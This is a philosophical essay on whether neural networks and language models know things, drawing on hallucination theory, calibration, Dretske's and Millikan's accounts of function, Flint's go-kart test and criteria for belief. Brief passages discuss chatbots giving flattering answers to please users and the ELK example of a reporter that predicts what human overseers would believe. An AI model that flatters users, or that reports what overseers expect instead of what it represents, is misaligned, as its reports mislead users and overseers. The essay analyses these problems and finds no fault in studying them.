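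The last term, δ, measures a kind of miscalibration. To calculate it, we take all the responses to which the model gives more than a certain small probability, and compare how often they occur in the model's output and in the training text. If people writing about birthdays rarely say "I don't know" and the model nearly always does, δ is large. Kalai and colleagues show that the first phase of training tends to keep δ small, because if it were large, the model could predict the text better just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

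The proof assumes that the training data contain no errors, that each fact can be written in only one way, and that each question comes up as often in use as it did in training. Kalai and colleagues expect even more errors when these assumptions fail. The assumption that the facts have no pattern matters more. It fits birthdays, but capitals are partly predictable because many are their country's largest city.

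The limit also applies to an average, so it doesn't show that any particular answer is unreliable. Canberra appears in many documents, and the theorem gives no reason to expect mistakes about it. An earlier version of the argument, *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), suggests the same about article titles, since few of them appear only once. But models do invent titles. In May 2025, Kalai and colleagues asked three popular chatbots for the title of Kalai's own dissertation, and each gave a different wrong title and the wrong year. They also asked DeepSeek-V3 for his birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. In three attempts it gave three different dates, all wrong. A few questions to models from early 2025 can't establish an error rate, but they show that a model may answer when it has no reliable way to get the answer.

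### Calibration

The theorem doesn't imply that a finished product must make these errors. A program that looked up answers in a database and otherwise said "I don't know" would make none. It would be badly calibrated as measured by δ, but that only means it would imitate the training text poorly.

In the more usual sense, a model is well calibrated if its confidence matches its accuracy. For example, when it is 70% confident, it is right about 70% of the time. Kalai and colleagues reprint OpenAI's results for GPT-4, a 2023 model, on multiple-choice questions. GPT-4 was well calibrated after the first phase of training, and less so after the later training that turned it into a chatbot.

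Kalai and colleagues attribute much of models' continued guessing to how developers test them. Of ten popular tests they examined, nine marked answers as right or wrong and gave no credit for "I don't know". On such a test, a guess can raise the score but never lower it. They suggest stating a penalty for wrong answers in the test's instructions. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses 9 and "I don't know" scores 0, a model with confidence c in its answer has an expected score of c − 9(1 − c) from answering, which is above zero only if c is more than 0.9.

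A model that follows this rule and is well calibrated will be right at least 90% of the time when it gives an answer. We can therefore also choose a type of process by the model's confidence instead of by the subject of the question. But the user needs to know how confident the model was. *The Polite Liar* describes a hypothetical model that answers 50 questions with 70% confidence and gets 35 right, which is perfect calibration. If it states every answer without expressing any doubt, its users will still be misled about 15 of them.

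Being well calibrated isn't the same as knowing. Someone who gives every flip of a fair coin a 50% chance of heads is perfectly calibrated but doesn't know how any of the coins will land.

### Truth-tracking profiles

A success rate on past questions does not show what would happen if the facts changed. In *Grounding Without Corrective Control* (August 2026), Reynolds proposes describing a language model by the routes through which facts can affect its answers. Reynolds uses the term "arrangement" for the model together with any documents, tools, sensors and human reviewers used for a given task. An arrangement's profile lists which routes are open and which of them can check the others. Reynolds calls this an account of truth-tracking, meaning a pattern of support that makes getting things right more likely, which is looser than Nozick's conditions.

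Two models might both answer "Canberra", one from its training and the other after searching the web. The first benefits from past corrections, because editors fixed mistakes in the encyclopedias that later became training text. Reynolds calls this derivative answerability. The second also has live answerability, because if the capital moved tomorrow, its search could find the news and change its answer. Training on text isn't enough to give a model even derivative answerability. A model trained on propaganda also inherits corrections, but the propagandists made them to persuade people rather than to get the facts right.

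Corrective control is the ability to detect and repair new errors. For Reynolds, an arrangement has it only if

1. changes in the relevant facts can reach the arrangement,
2. it can detect that something is wrong,
3. the check doesn't just repeat the original mistake,
4. the check is specific enough to show what needs fixing, and
5. the arrangement then makes the correction in time.

All five have to work together. Suppose a monitor compares a thermometer with a separate standard and correctly raises an alarm when the thermometer drifts. If everyone ignores the alarm, the arrangement still lacks corrective control. A model that checks its answer about Palau against a website has a different weakness if another copy of the model wrote the website, because the website may well contain the same mistake.

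A model answering from its training alone has no corrective control over facts that have changed since. If a user points out a mistake, the model may correct itself for the rest of that conversation, but the next user will get the old answer unless something stores the correction. Developers now often train models against automatic checks, such as tests that run a piece of code. Reynolds says these checks give the training process corrective control, but the finished model doesn't keep it.

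A model can be very reliable without corrective control. It could be right about 99.9% of capitals and have no way to discover that a country had moved its capital. Reynolds therefore treats reliability as a separate matter, but thinks profiles can help with the generality problem. The process type might be "answering medical questions with access to published guidelines" instead of "answering medical questions". One has to choose the type based on how the arrangement is built, before seeing how well it performs.

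The theory predicts that access to guidelines will help with questions about recommended treatments, and that a measuring instrument will help with questions about a particular patient's current state. It would count against the theory if access to guidelines alone helped equally with both. Reynolds admits that a simpler theory, which considers only what information the arrangement receives, predicts the same pattern. The paper proposes further tests to distinguish the two theories, but its method of comparing them has so far been tried only on simulated data.

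Corrective control would be too strict as a general requirement for knowledge, and Reynolds doesn't propose it as one. A castaway with no radio can't find out whether Australia has moved its capital, but she still knows that it's Canberra. She doesn't know today's price of petrol there, even if she guesses it correctly from the price when she left. The price changes so often that her belief could easily have been false, and so could a language model's answer about the price if it relies on last year's text.

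## What the internal state is for: function and error

When a dead leaf makes the bird classifier produce its "bird" pattern, the classifier seems to have made a mistake. Information alone can't explain how this could be a mistake, because information in Dretske's sense is always true. At most, the pattern carries the information that there is either a bird or a leaf of a certain shape, and if it means nothing more than this, the classifier was right.

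Beliefs can be false, so anyone who thinks knowledge is belief caused by information has to explain how a state can be about birds when no bird is there. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* traces the best-known version of this difficulty, the disjunction problem, to a 1984 paper by Jerry Fodor. The problem is to explain why a state that either a bird or a leaf can cause means "bird" instead of the disjunction "bird or leaf". The usual solution is that the state has a function, which it can fail to perform.

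### What the learner was taught

Dretske's first solution starts from maps. Blue ink on a map means that there is water at that place, even if there isn't any, because map-makers use blue ink to carry information about water. Nobody assigns functions to brain states in this way, but Dretske thought that learning gives them functions in a similar way. A teacher shows a child birds and other things, and corrects the child's answers, until the child has an internal state that responds to the information that something is a bird. If the child later sees an aeroplane and says "bird", the same kind of state has occurred. It represents the aeroplane as a bird, so the child has a false belief.

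This solution needs a line between learning and what comes after. Fodor objected that there is no principled place to draw it. If an aeroplane flies past during the last lesson and the child says "bird", it is unclear whether the child has made a mistake or is still settling what "bird" means. He also argued that a clear line wouldn't help. If an aeroplane had flown past during the lessons, the child would have called it a bird, so even then either a bird or an aeroplane would have produced the state. If one replies that the teacher would have corrected the child, then the meaning depends on what the teacher would have done, and not just on what information the state carried.

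*Naturalizing Semantics* also argues that the appeal to learning doesn't explain how error is possible. If a state indicates birds as a matter of natural law, it's hard to see how it could later occur without a bird. Dretske could answer that the learning took place in good conditions and mistakes happen in worse ones, but some leaves look like birds even in good light.

For a network, we at least know when a round of training ends, because the weights stop changing. But the classifier was probably still misclassifying some training pictures at that point. If so, its pattern never carried, in Dretske's strict sense, the information that there was a bird, and his first solution can't explain how the pattern came to mean "bird".

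In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske relied more heavily on function. In Stich's summary, an animal has an internal state C that indicates some condition F, and conditioning links C to a movement because C indicates F. C then has the function of indicating F, which makes it a representation of F. Suppose a pigeon gets food for pecking when a red light is on. The brain state that responds to red light comes to cause pecking because it indicates red light. If pressure on the pigeon's eye later triggers the same state in the dark, the pigeon misrepresents the light as being on.

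### Functions from selection

Ruth Millikan had published a more general account of function in 1984. Roughly, a thing's function is whatever its ancestors did that helps explain why there are more things of that kind. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise. Pumping helps explain why we have hearts, because it kept our ancestors alive, but the noise doesn't. So the function of a heart is to pump blood, even if it has stopped.

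A thing can have a function it rarely performs. The function of sperm is to fertilise eggs, but most never do. *The Vector Grounding Problem* (Coelho Mollo and Millière, 2023) points out that prey animals may often react to predators that aren't there, because a false alarm does much less harm than a missed predator. Their alarm states still have the function of detecting predators. So a function explains how a state can be wrong, but it doesn't make the state reliable, and knowledge will need some further condition.

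Hearts have a function but don't represent anything, so representation must require something more. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* (2024) explains Millikan's extra condition using the dance with which honeybees direct one another to nectar. The dance works because its features correspond to where the nectar is. A state or signal represents something when it performs its function through such a correspondence. The dance is false if there is no nectar at the location it indicates.

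Philosophers who agree that a state has a function may still disagree about what that function is. Frogs and toads snap at small, dark, moving things, which in the wild are mostly insects. According to *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (Goldstein and Levinstein, 2024), Karen Neander holds that the state behind the snapping represents something small, dark and moving. Nicholas Shea holds that it represents a fly, or something nutritious, because catching food explains why frogs kept the habit. If you flick a pellet past a frog and it snaps, the frog has made a mistake on Shea's view but not on Neander's. *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?* (Williams, 2025) adopts Shea's approach.

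### Plantinga's design plan

Millikan used function to explain what a state is about. Alvin Plantinga made it part of what turns a true belief into knowledge. In *Warrant and Proper Function* (1993), he requires, roughly, that

1. the faculties that produced the belief were working properly,
2. they were in the kind of environment they were designed for,
3. the part of their design plan that produced the belief was aimed at truth, and
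4. the plan is a good one, so that beliefs produced in this way are very likely to be true.

The plan may come from God or from evolution.

Plantinga wanted to exclude accidentally reliable beliefs from knowledge. Suppose a rare brain lesion gives its victims many absurd beliefs, along with the belief that they have a brain lesion. That last belief is true whenever the lesion produces it, so the process behind it is perfectly reliable. But a victim with no other evidence doesn't know they have a lesion. According to Plantinga, this is because the belief comes from damage rather than from a faculty working as it should.

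In another of his cases, someone travels to a distant planet where invisible elephants give off radiation that makes humans believe a trumpet is playing nearby. The traveller's brain is working properly, but it was designed for Earth's environment. If a trumpet happens to be playing in a soundproof box, the traveller's belief is true but isn't knowledge.

The requirement that the plan aim at truth rules out useful illusions. Seriously ill people may be more confident of recovery than the statistics justify, and this optimism may help them recover. Their minds might be working as they should, but the optimism is there to keep them alive, not to give them true beliefs.

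Plantinga's conditions apply naturally to networks, which have designers in the ordinary sense. A bird classifier trained on pictures of a forest is in the wrong environment if a customer points it at an airport runway. Like the patient's optimism, the flattering answers of a chatbot trained to please its users may come from a system that is working perfectly. But designers usually plan only what the whole network should do, not its internal states, which come out of training.

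### A creature with no history

These accounts make function depend on history, and a thought experiment by Donald Davidson (1987) suggests that this is a mistake. Lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp and, by chance, turns it into an exact physical copy of Davidson. This copy, Swampman, greets Davidson's friends and seems to talk about the weather, but he has no ancestors and has never learned anything. *Swampman, Etiology, and Content* describes how critics use this case against theories that base the content of mental states on selection or learning. Such theories imply that Swampman has no beliefs, although he behaves exactly like a man who has them.

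Some philosophers accept this. Davidson himself thought the copy couldn't recognise his friends, because it had never met them. Others reply that their theory is about what beliefs actually are, much as a chemical theory of water is about what water is, and that an imaginary creature can't refute it. On Shea's account, Swampman might also acquire functions fairly soon, once it had fed itself and learned a few things, because functions can come from learning or from the way a state helps a single organism to survive.

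Suppose a random number generator happens to produce exactly the weights of a trained language model. This copy will answer "Canberra" when asked for the capital of Australia, but the city had no influence on its weights. The causal theory already implies that the copy doesn't know the capital, so we don't need to appeal to function to reach that conclusion.

A copy of the bird classifier produced at random is a harder case. Birds cause its "bird" pattern just as reliably as they do in the original, and it lacks only the history. If the history is what makes the pattern mean "bird", then when a dead leaf causes the pattern, the original is wrong and the copy isn't, even though both do exactly the same calculation. This is odd, but it would be odder still if the arithmetic itself set the standard for being right. In practice the copy would soon have a function, since anyone who installed it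 to watch for birds would give it one.

### Does training give a network functions?

*Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) treats gradient descent, the usual way of adjusting a network's weights during training, as a form of cumulative selection. It considers the objection that, unlike mutations, the changes aren't random, because they are calculated from the error. Goldstein and Levinstein think this difference doesn't matter. Whether or not the changes are random, a feature persists because of what it contributes, and that gives us a standard for when it is working normally.

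This seems right, and the argument doesn't depend on calling gradient descent a form of selection. Shea counts learning from feedback as a separate source of functions, and Coelho Mollo and Millière agree that learning may be enough. But a state has a function only if its contribution to lower error explains why training produced or kept it, so some states in a trained network may have none. They may be left over from the random initial weights, or be side effects, like the thump of the heart.

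This affects interpretability research, which tries to work out what a network's internal states represent. *Misrepresentation as a Barrier for Interp (Part I)*, a dialogue on an AI safety forum between two people called John and Steve, argues that most methods in the field don't allow for error. Suppose a network has a state for horses, and a cow at night sometimes sets it off. A researcher who looks for a state that occurs when and only when there is a horse will reject this one, or conclude that it stands for several unrelated things. In fact it may stand for horses and sometimes be wrong. John suggests finding out what training optimised the state for, as well as what sets it off. (Harding, too, makes the possibility of misrepresentation a condition for representation in language models.)

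One commenter on the dialogue preferred to explain error in terms of prediction. If the state leads someone to expect a horse when they shine a torch on the animal, and they see a cow, they were wrong. If they expected a horse or a cow with equal confidence, the state may have meant "horse or cow at night". This test doesn't depend on history, so it would work for Swampman. But the bird classifier makes no predictions beyond its label, and a language model predicts text. As Steve says, a model that repeats a common falsehood may be predicting the next token very well.

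### Truth as a means of predicting text

Suppose 70% of the sentences in the training text that begin "The capital of Australia is" continue with "Canberra" and 30% with "Sydney". The model does best in the first phase of training if it gives the two names probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. This phase does not penalise "Sydney" for being false. Williams concludes that a model with only this training has the task of producing probable text, whether or not it is true.

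*Large language models and linguistic intentionality* supports a similar conclusion with a thought experiment. Developers could train a model on a complicated artificial language whose words don't refer to anything. The model would probably learn to continue the text very well, so success at prediction can't by itself give a model's states the function of representing the world.

But as Herrmann and Levinstein replied to Shanahan, a system can track the truth as a means to some other goal. Suppose half of the sentences about Australia come from careful writers, who put "Canberra" 98% of the time, and half from careless ones, who put it 42% of the time. A model that can't tell the writers apart has about 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the next name, while one that can has about 0.56 bits on average. Across thousands of subjects, it might be efficient to keep track of what is true and then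 adjust for who is writing. Williams describes a model that does this, imitating someone with a poor grasp of geography by starting from the real capitals and moving its answer away from them.

Such a means seems to have a function of its own, as the heart does. Natural selection favours whatever helps organisms reproduce, but the heart has the function of pumping blood, because that is how it helped. Coelho Mollo and Millière make a similar suggestion about a model trained only on lists of moves in the board game Othello. Its immediate task was to predict the next item in the list. If the best way to do this was to learn the rules and keep track of the board, the model may also have acquired the function of predicting legal moves.

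An internal state can then fail to perform its function even though the model as a whole succeeds at predicting text. In an example from Williams, Poland moves its capital from Warsaw to Kraków, but the news hardly spreads and people go on writing "Warsaw". "Warsaw" is still the best prediction, but if the model has an internal state whose function is to track Poland's capital, that state is now false.

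The thought experiment about the artificial language doesn't rule out that models track the truth, since that language describes no facts to track. Herrmann and Levinstein call truth-tracking only a live hypothesis, while Goldstein and Levinstein suggest that training on text does select for tracking the world. However, a model could achieve the same 0.56 bits by learning what careful writers say about Australia, without representing which city is the capital.

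### True, or commonly asserted?

A state that helped a model predict text might therefore have the function of marking statements as true, or of marking them as commonly asserted. In ordinary text the two properties mostly occur together. Herrmann and Levinstein list other properties that are hard to separate from truth in the data researchers use, such as being true and easy to check online, or being true and believed by most Westerners.

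Dretske faced the same kind of problem with water. Everything a child learns to call "water" contains oxygen atoms, so he had to explain why the child's state means "water" and not "contains oxygen". He proposed testing the child with things that contain oxygen but aren't water, such as rust and air. If the child doesn't call them water, the child hasn't learned to respond to oxygen.

For a language model, the test has to vary truth and assertion separately:

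| Statement | True? | Commonly asserted? |
|---|---|---|
| Canberra is the capital of Australia | yes | yes |
| Canberra is not the capital of Peru | yes | no |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | no | yes |
| Canberra is the capital of Peru | no | no |

If the state groups the first two statements together, it is responding to something closer to truth than to assertion. But nearly everyone would agree that Canberra isn't the capital of Peru, so the second row doesn't separate truth from what people believe. Misconceptions such as the one about the Great Wall separate the two better. Researchers have run tests of this general kind with probes.

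Williams proposes changing the network instead of the statements. A researcher would adjust the activations to match the real country-capital pairs more closely, and then to match the pairs of names that most often occur together. The two sets of pairs differ in some cases, since "Australia" may well occur more often with "Sydney" than with "Canberra", and "Nigeria" more often with "Lagos" than with "Abuja". If the network relies on the real pairs, the first change should improve its performance more. For a model trained only to predict text, better performance means more probable text rather than more correct answers.

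Dretske's test is in tension with his earlier example. The child who called an aeroplane a bird was responding to something that birds and aeroplanes share. If we go by responses alone, the child's word means "flying thing" and the child made no mistake. Similarly, a model's state that marks the claim about the Great Wall as true might be a state for truth that has gone wrong, or a state for common assertion that is working well. To decide, we have to ask whether training would have treated this response as an error. Training on text prediction would not have, if most of the text repeated the claim.

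### What a person would think

Later training can count falsehood as an error, since the people whose ratings shape a chatbot often judge its answers partly on truthfulness. Williams thinks, as do Coelho Mollo and Millière, that this training can give a model the function of producing true statements, because it discourages false answers for being false. *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* objects that it would be odd for such a small part of training to determine whether a model's states are about the world, when most of its abilities come from the first phase. But an ability is different from a function, and a little training can give a function to an ability that already exists, as when a dog that already barks is trained to guard a house.

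The more serious difficulty is that raters can reward only what they think is true. If they believe the Great Wall is visible from the Moon, they will reward the model for saying so. Automatic checks partly avoid this problem because whether code passes a test doesn't depend on anyone's opinion of it, but code can pass a test and still be wrong.

In a 2021 report on eliciting latent knowledge, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu illustrate the same difficulty with an imaginary vault that guards a diamond. One network predicts what the vault's cameras will show. Developers train a second part, the reporter, to answer questions about the vault, such as whether the diamond is still there. They train it on cases where people can work out the right answer. The reporter might learn to translate what the first network represents about the diamond, or it might learn to predict what a person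 watching the cameras would think. Both methods give the same answers in training and differ only when people would be fooled, for example if a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the camera.

On a historical account of function, it's unclear which of these jobs the reporter has. Its answers earned high scores because they matched what people thought, and people thought what they did because of where the diamond was. The dispute is the same as the one about the frog, with human opinion in place of the small dark thing and the diamond in place of the fly. More training cases of the same kind wouldn't settle it. Even if the developers staged thefts with a photograph in front of the camera and rewarded the reporter for saying that the diamond was gone, it could pass those cases by predicting what the developers would think, since they know about the photograph.

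## Whether information must guide behaviour to count as knowledge

An unusually wide fifth ring in a tree from a dry region indicates that a lot of rain fell in the tree's fifth year. Lockery and Stich (1989), in *Prospects for Animal Models of Mental Representation*, use this example to show how easily one thing can indicate another. The ring is a reliable sign of the rain that caused it, but nobody would say that the tree knows it rained. One explanation is that the width of the ring makes no difference to what the tree does. Likewise, a year of bird pictures on a memory card makes no difference to what the card does. On this view, a state that carries information without guiding the system's behaviour is a record rather than knowledge.

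In *Explaining Behavior* (1988), Dretske holds that a belief must help guide behaviour, an idea he takes from Frank Ramsey and David Armstrong, who described a belief as a map by which we steer. On this account, if knowledge is belief caused by information, neither the tree nor the memory card knows anything.

### How meaning could matter to a movement

Dretske wanted the state to guide behaviour because of what it indicates, which is a harder condition to meet than having some effect on behaviour. His example, which *Dretske and the causality of reasons* quotes, is a soprano whose high notes shatter a glass. The words she sings have a meaning, but the glass would have broken even if they were nonsense.

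Brain states might be like her song, with effects that don't depend on what they mean. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* illustrates this with another of Dretske's examples, a coin in a vending machine. A coin is genuine because of where it was made, but the machine responds only to features such as its size and weight, so a good counterfeit works just as well. Similarly, a unit in a neural network multiplies and adds the numbers it receives, whether or not they carry information about birds.

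Dretske's answer depends on a distinction between triggering and structuring causes. Suppose a friend's garage door opens on a warm day because the heat bent a metal strip in a thermostat, which closed a circuit and started the door's motor. The rise in temperature is the triggering cause. The structuring cause is whatever led someone to wire the thermostat to the door, perhaps your friend's discovery that opening the door cools the house. The structuring cause explains why the bent strip opens the door instead of, say, ringing the doorbell. In an example from *Psychological vs. biological explanations of behavior*, moving a mouse triggers the movement of the cursor, and the hardware and programming are the structuring causes.

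For Dretske, a piece of behaviour is the whole process in which an internal state causes a movement, so explaining the behaviour means explaining why that state causes that movement. He thinks learning can make the state's meaning part of the explanation. Lockery and Stich use the example of a rat that gets food for pressing a lever, but only while a light is on. A state of its brain, C, comes to cause the pressing because it indicates that the light is on. If the food hadn't depended on the light, learning wouldn't have connected C to the pressing. After training, the light triggers the press, and the past connection between C and the light helps explain why C has this effect.

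Lockery and Stich compared this account with what biologists knew about a sea slug, *Aplysia*, which pulls in its gill when something touches a fleshy spout on its body. If experimenters pair activity in one touch-sensitive nerve cell with a shock to the tail, that cell's connection to the gill's motor cell strengthens in a way that the connections of unpaired cells don't. This learning creates no new wiring, but Lockery and Stich think it fits Dretske's account, because what a cell indicates explains why its connection grew stronger and not another's.

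Training a neural network also adjusts the strength of existing connections. If a pattern in one of the bird classifier's middle layers usually occurs with birds, strengthening its effect on the label "bird" reduces the error. When a new picture triggers the label, the pattern's past correlation with birds helps explain why the pattern leads to that label.

### Whether the meaning does any work

Critics doubted that this gives meaning the role Dretske wanted. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that learning has already connected the rat's brain state to the lever by the time the rat presses it, whereas we normally think beliefs matter when we act. And even during learning, brain cells respond only to their immediate surroundings, not to their relation to a light across the cage. Dretske could reply that the connection wouldn't have formed if the brain state hadn't indicated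 the light, but this works only if that kind of dependence is enough to make the relation to the light a cause.

Ludwig (1993), in *Dretske on Explaining Behavior*, argues that C's representing the light can't explain how C gained control of the pressing. On Dretske's account, C gained that control because it indicated the light, and only then began to represent the light.

Dretske replied at a conference in 1991 that the meaning of a state points to the features that do the causing, even though the meaning isn't one of those features. Ludwig asks why we shouldn't then mention those earlier features directly and leave meaning out.

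Ludwig seems right that this reply gives up the claim that meaning is itself a cause. But the guidance condition on knowledge requires only that the state affect what the system does, and that it do so because it indicated the relevant fact. The rat's brain state can meet both requirements even if its "meaning" is just a convenient summary of its history.

Ludwig's other objection matters more for knowledge. The rat's state leads to one kind of movement, but the effects of a human belief depend on the person's other beliefs and desires. Someone who knows that Canberra is the capital of Australia might use this to answer a quiz question, plan a visit to parliament, or mislead a rival quiz team. Dretske would have to say that learning gives the state a role in combination with many other states, and Ludwig doubts that simple rewards could give it such a role.

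Language models get more varied training than the rat. The fact about Canberra helps to predict news reports, travel guides and quiz books, so a single state that affected all these predictions could reduce the error on each. But some models had to learn facts almost separately in English and Arabic, which suggests that training can also produce separate habits, each tied to a particular kind of text.

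### The go-kart test

Flint's series on the physical definition of knowledge reached the same issue from another direction. Mutual information could not explain why a computer that models its surroundings knows more than one that only records them, so *Knowledge is not just precipitation of action* (Flint, 2021) considers defining knowledge by its effect on what a system can do.

Suppose a computer has to send a message to a satellite and has enough power for only one attempt. At first it has no information about where the satellite is, and its chance of eventually finding the satellite is about the same for every position. As it picks up signals, it settles on one position and prepares to transmit there. It will then do very well if the satellite is in that position and badly if it is anywhere else. Gaining knowledge has made the computer's performance more dependent on the world being a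 certain way.

This seems odd, because knowledge usually makes people more flexible. Flint gives the example of someone from a community without technology who learns to use a search engine. They can now find food, housing and health care much more easily. But they would do worse than before in a world where search engines gave false answers.

Flint turns this idea into a test, using a computer-driven go-kart with a camera:

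1. Let the kart approach a right turn, so that its computer can estimate the shape of the turn and plan a path.
2. Just as it enters the turn, freeze the world and replace the right turn with a left one.
3. See how well the kart takes the left turn.
4. Compare this with how well it would have taken the same left turn if it had approached it normally.
5. Repeat this with many similar tracks. The more the kart's performance suffers, on the whole, from being moved, the more knowledge it had accumulated about its original track.

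Now compare it with two simpler karts. One drives straight until it hits a wall, corrects its direction slightly and carries on. The other drives in the same way but also records everything its sensors detect on a hard drive. These times for the left turn are invented:

| Kart | After a normal approach | After a sudden move | Time lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plans its path from the camera | 5 seconds | 8 seconds | 3 seconds |
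| Drives until it hits a wall | 9 seconds | 9 seconds | 0 seconds |
| Drives until it hits a wall, and records | 9 seconds | 9 seconds | 0 seconds |

The planning kart is faster in both cases, and it is the only one whose performance depends on information it has already gathered about the track. The recording kart stores more information about the track, but nothing on its hard drive affects its steering. The test therefore distinguishes a record of the track from a model of it, which measuring mutual information could not do.

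A system's past can also affect its performance without giving it any knowledge. Suppose the first track is muddy and mud sticks to the kart's tyres. The kart will then do worse on a dry track than if it had started there, so the test would count the mud as knowledge. We could avoid this by also requiring that whatever the kart picked up on the first track made it better at driving on that track.

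For a neural network, the result depends on when we make the switch. If we move the bird classifier's camera to another tree between pictures, the classifier does as well as if the camera had always been there, because it processes each picture separately. But if we replace the bird with an empty branch when the network has computed only half its layers, the remaining layers will continue from the old activations and produce the label "bird", which is now wrong. So the test can detect the information the classifier has about this particular bird only if we make the switch during the computation.

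We can apply the same test to training. Imagine a world where Melbourne stayed the capital of Australia, and a language model trained on text from that world. If we moved a model from our world into that one, it would do worse on questions about Australia's capital than the model trained there. By Flint's test, our model has accumulated knowledge about the capital.

### The map that nobody used

Flint then gives a counterexample to the proposal. A ship's crew accurately maps a coastline, but the ship sinks before anyone uses or shares the map. No action ever depends on the map, so the proposal implies that no knowledge was accumulating on the ship. Yet anyone who had gone aboard could have watched the crew drawing an accurate map, and Flint thinks it would be strange to deny that this was knowledge just because nobody used it later.

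People know many things they never act on. Someone who reads that Canberra is the capital of Australia and dies that night without mentioning it still knew it for a few hours. If a crew's map had to be used to count as knowledge, whether they knew the coast on Tuesday could depend on whether their ship sank on Wednesday before they used it.

We could instead count information as knowledge if some user could read it. Charlie Steiner suggests in a comment on Flint's post that we call the map knowledge because we expect people to be able to read maps. O'Brien, in *How Does Mind Matter?*, similarly holds that a map doesn't represent anything independently of its users, though it can make them think about the places it shows. This helps explain why maps are useful, but it's too weak a test of who knows something. An engineer could learn something from the recording kart's hard drive, as anyone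 could from an atlas, but it wouldn't follow that the hard drive or the atlas knew it.

A better option is to require only a disposition to use the information. The crew would have steered by their map if they had sailed back along the coast, and that could be enough for them to know where the rocks were. In another comment on Flint's post, John Wentworth gives the example of a medieval smith who may want to treat iron differently depending on what it contains. If the smith can't tell two kinds of iron apart, he has to treat them the same way. If someone gives him a piece of paper marked with a different symbol for each kind, he can treat them differently, so the information gives him more options whether or not he ever uses them.

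This option needs a limit, because the recording kart would also use its data if an engineer rewired its steering. We can allow changes to a system's circumstances but not to how it works. The crew could already read maps, so they needed only a reason to turn back, whereas the kart would need rebuilding. This limit isn't always sharp for people, who can learn new skills, but it gives sensible results for the ship and the kart. The go-kart test can still provide evidence of this disposition if we choose a suitable task, such as asking the crew to sail back in the dark.

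### Unused facts inside a network

Suppose a language model has learned that Ngerulmud is the capital of Palau, but nobody has asked it about Palau. If knowledge required use after training, the model would come to know this fact only when somebody asked, even though the question contains no information about which town is the capital. It's more plausible that the model, like the crew, already meets the guidance condition if an ordinary question would lead it to use the stored fact.

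We can draw the limit more sharply for models than for people, because a prompt changes the model's circumstances, while further training changes its weights and so how it works. But the prompt must not supply the answer, as an article about Palau would.

The model's fact also differs from the unused map because it was used during training. The model repeatedly predicted text about Palau, and the adjustments that stored the fact improved those predictions. On Dretske's account, this earlier use may have given the model's internal state the function of indicating the capital, even if no user ever asks about it.

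A network can also hold information in a form that its later layers can't use. O'Brien points out that a thermostat works because its metal strip bends as the temperature changes. A strip that warmed without bending would still carry information about the temperature, but it couldn't operate the switch.

Suppose one layer of the bird classifier produces two numbers, which are 3 and 1 when a bird faces left and 1 and 3 when it faces right. Every unit in the next layer gives the two numbers equal weights, so each unit's total depends only on their sum, which is 4 in both cases. The difference between the numbers shows which way the bird is facing, but that difference cannot affect the output for any picture unless the weights change.

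The classifier is then like the recording kart. It has no disposition to use the information about direction, and since the difference has no effect on the label, training can't have kept it for that reason. A researcher could easily read the direction from the two numbers with a probe, but that would show only that the researcher can know which way the bird is facing.

If further training then gave one unit in the next layer weights of 1 and −1, its total would be 2 for a bird facing left and −2 for one facing right. Later layers could begin to use the direction. The network might then know which way a bird is facing, even though the camera and the earlier layers would supply no more information than before.

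## Whether a network has beliefs, and whether knowing requires reasons

A state can carry information about a fact and guide what a network does without being knowledge. Dretske, Goldman and most of the other philosophers discussed so far treat knowledge as a kind of belief, so on their views a network with no beliefs knows nothing. Rosenschein's definition is an exception, since it applies to any machine with states, even a light switch.

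Whoever knows something believes it, so if language models know facts such as the capital of France, they have beliefs. In *Are Language Models Rational?*, Hofweber, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) think it is too quick to conclude that models have beliefs because they seem to know such facts. People can learn which animals passed by from tracks in the snow, though the snow knows nothing, and a model's correct answers might be like the tracks. We therefore need separate evidence of belief before we can say that a model knows.

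### Parrots and imaginings

Shanahan doubted that a system that only predicts sequences could know anything. The linguist Emily Bender similarly doubts that language models understand what words mean, and *Grandes modelos de lenguaje* (2025) summarises her case. Bender and her colleagues call the models "stochastic parrots" because they repeat patterns from their training text and pick words by chance rather than for their meaning. She compares a model to someone who knows no Thai, not even the alphabet, and is locked in a library of Thai books. With unlimited time, this person might learn the patterns well enough to produce suitable replies, but would never understand the language. If the same is true of a model, the state that leads it to answer "Canberra" isn't about a city, so it can't be a belief about one.

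Herrmann and Levinstein mention two replies. Mandelkern and Linzen argue on externalist grounds that a model's words can refer to things. Roughly, "Canberra" refers to the city because of how people have used the name, regardless of what is happening inside the speaker. Piantadosi and Hill hold that meaning comes from the roles concepts play in relation to one another, which a model could learn from text. The dispute is still open, and *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) calls it highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs.

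Hofweber and colleagues point out that a model's states might represent the world without being beliefs. A belief is supposed to be true, while something imagined need not be. If you don't own a castle, your belief that you own one is defective, but there's nothing wrong with imagining it. In the first phase of training, a language model's states are supposed to help predict text, so a false picture of the world would serve just as well if it were simpler and predicted the text equally well. Hofweber and colleagues conclude that a model with only this training generally has no beliefs, even if it contains an accurate picture of the world. A model may acquire beliefs if people then reward it for truthful answers, if its developers chose the training text for being true, or if it has a camera.

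This conclusion seems too strong, because a state could have the function of tracking the truth even if that tracking serves only to predict text. The disagreement matters less for chatbots, which have all had further training.

### Four standards for belief

Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal state would have to be like for it to be useful to call it a belief. They look for a way in which the model marks claims as true or false and uses the marks in working out what to say. They propose four standards:

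- Accuracy: the claims that the model marks as true are mostly true, on subjects where we would expect it to be right.
- Coherence: the marks are consistent. If the model marks "Canberra is the capital of Australia" as true, it marks the denial as false, gives paraphrases the same mark, and can also mark longer claims built with "and" or "or".
- Uniformity: the model marks truth in the same way on different subjects, so one method of reading the marks works for cities, numbers and plants.
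- Use: the model relies on the marks as one relies on beliefs.

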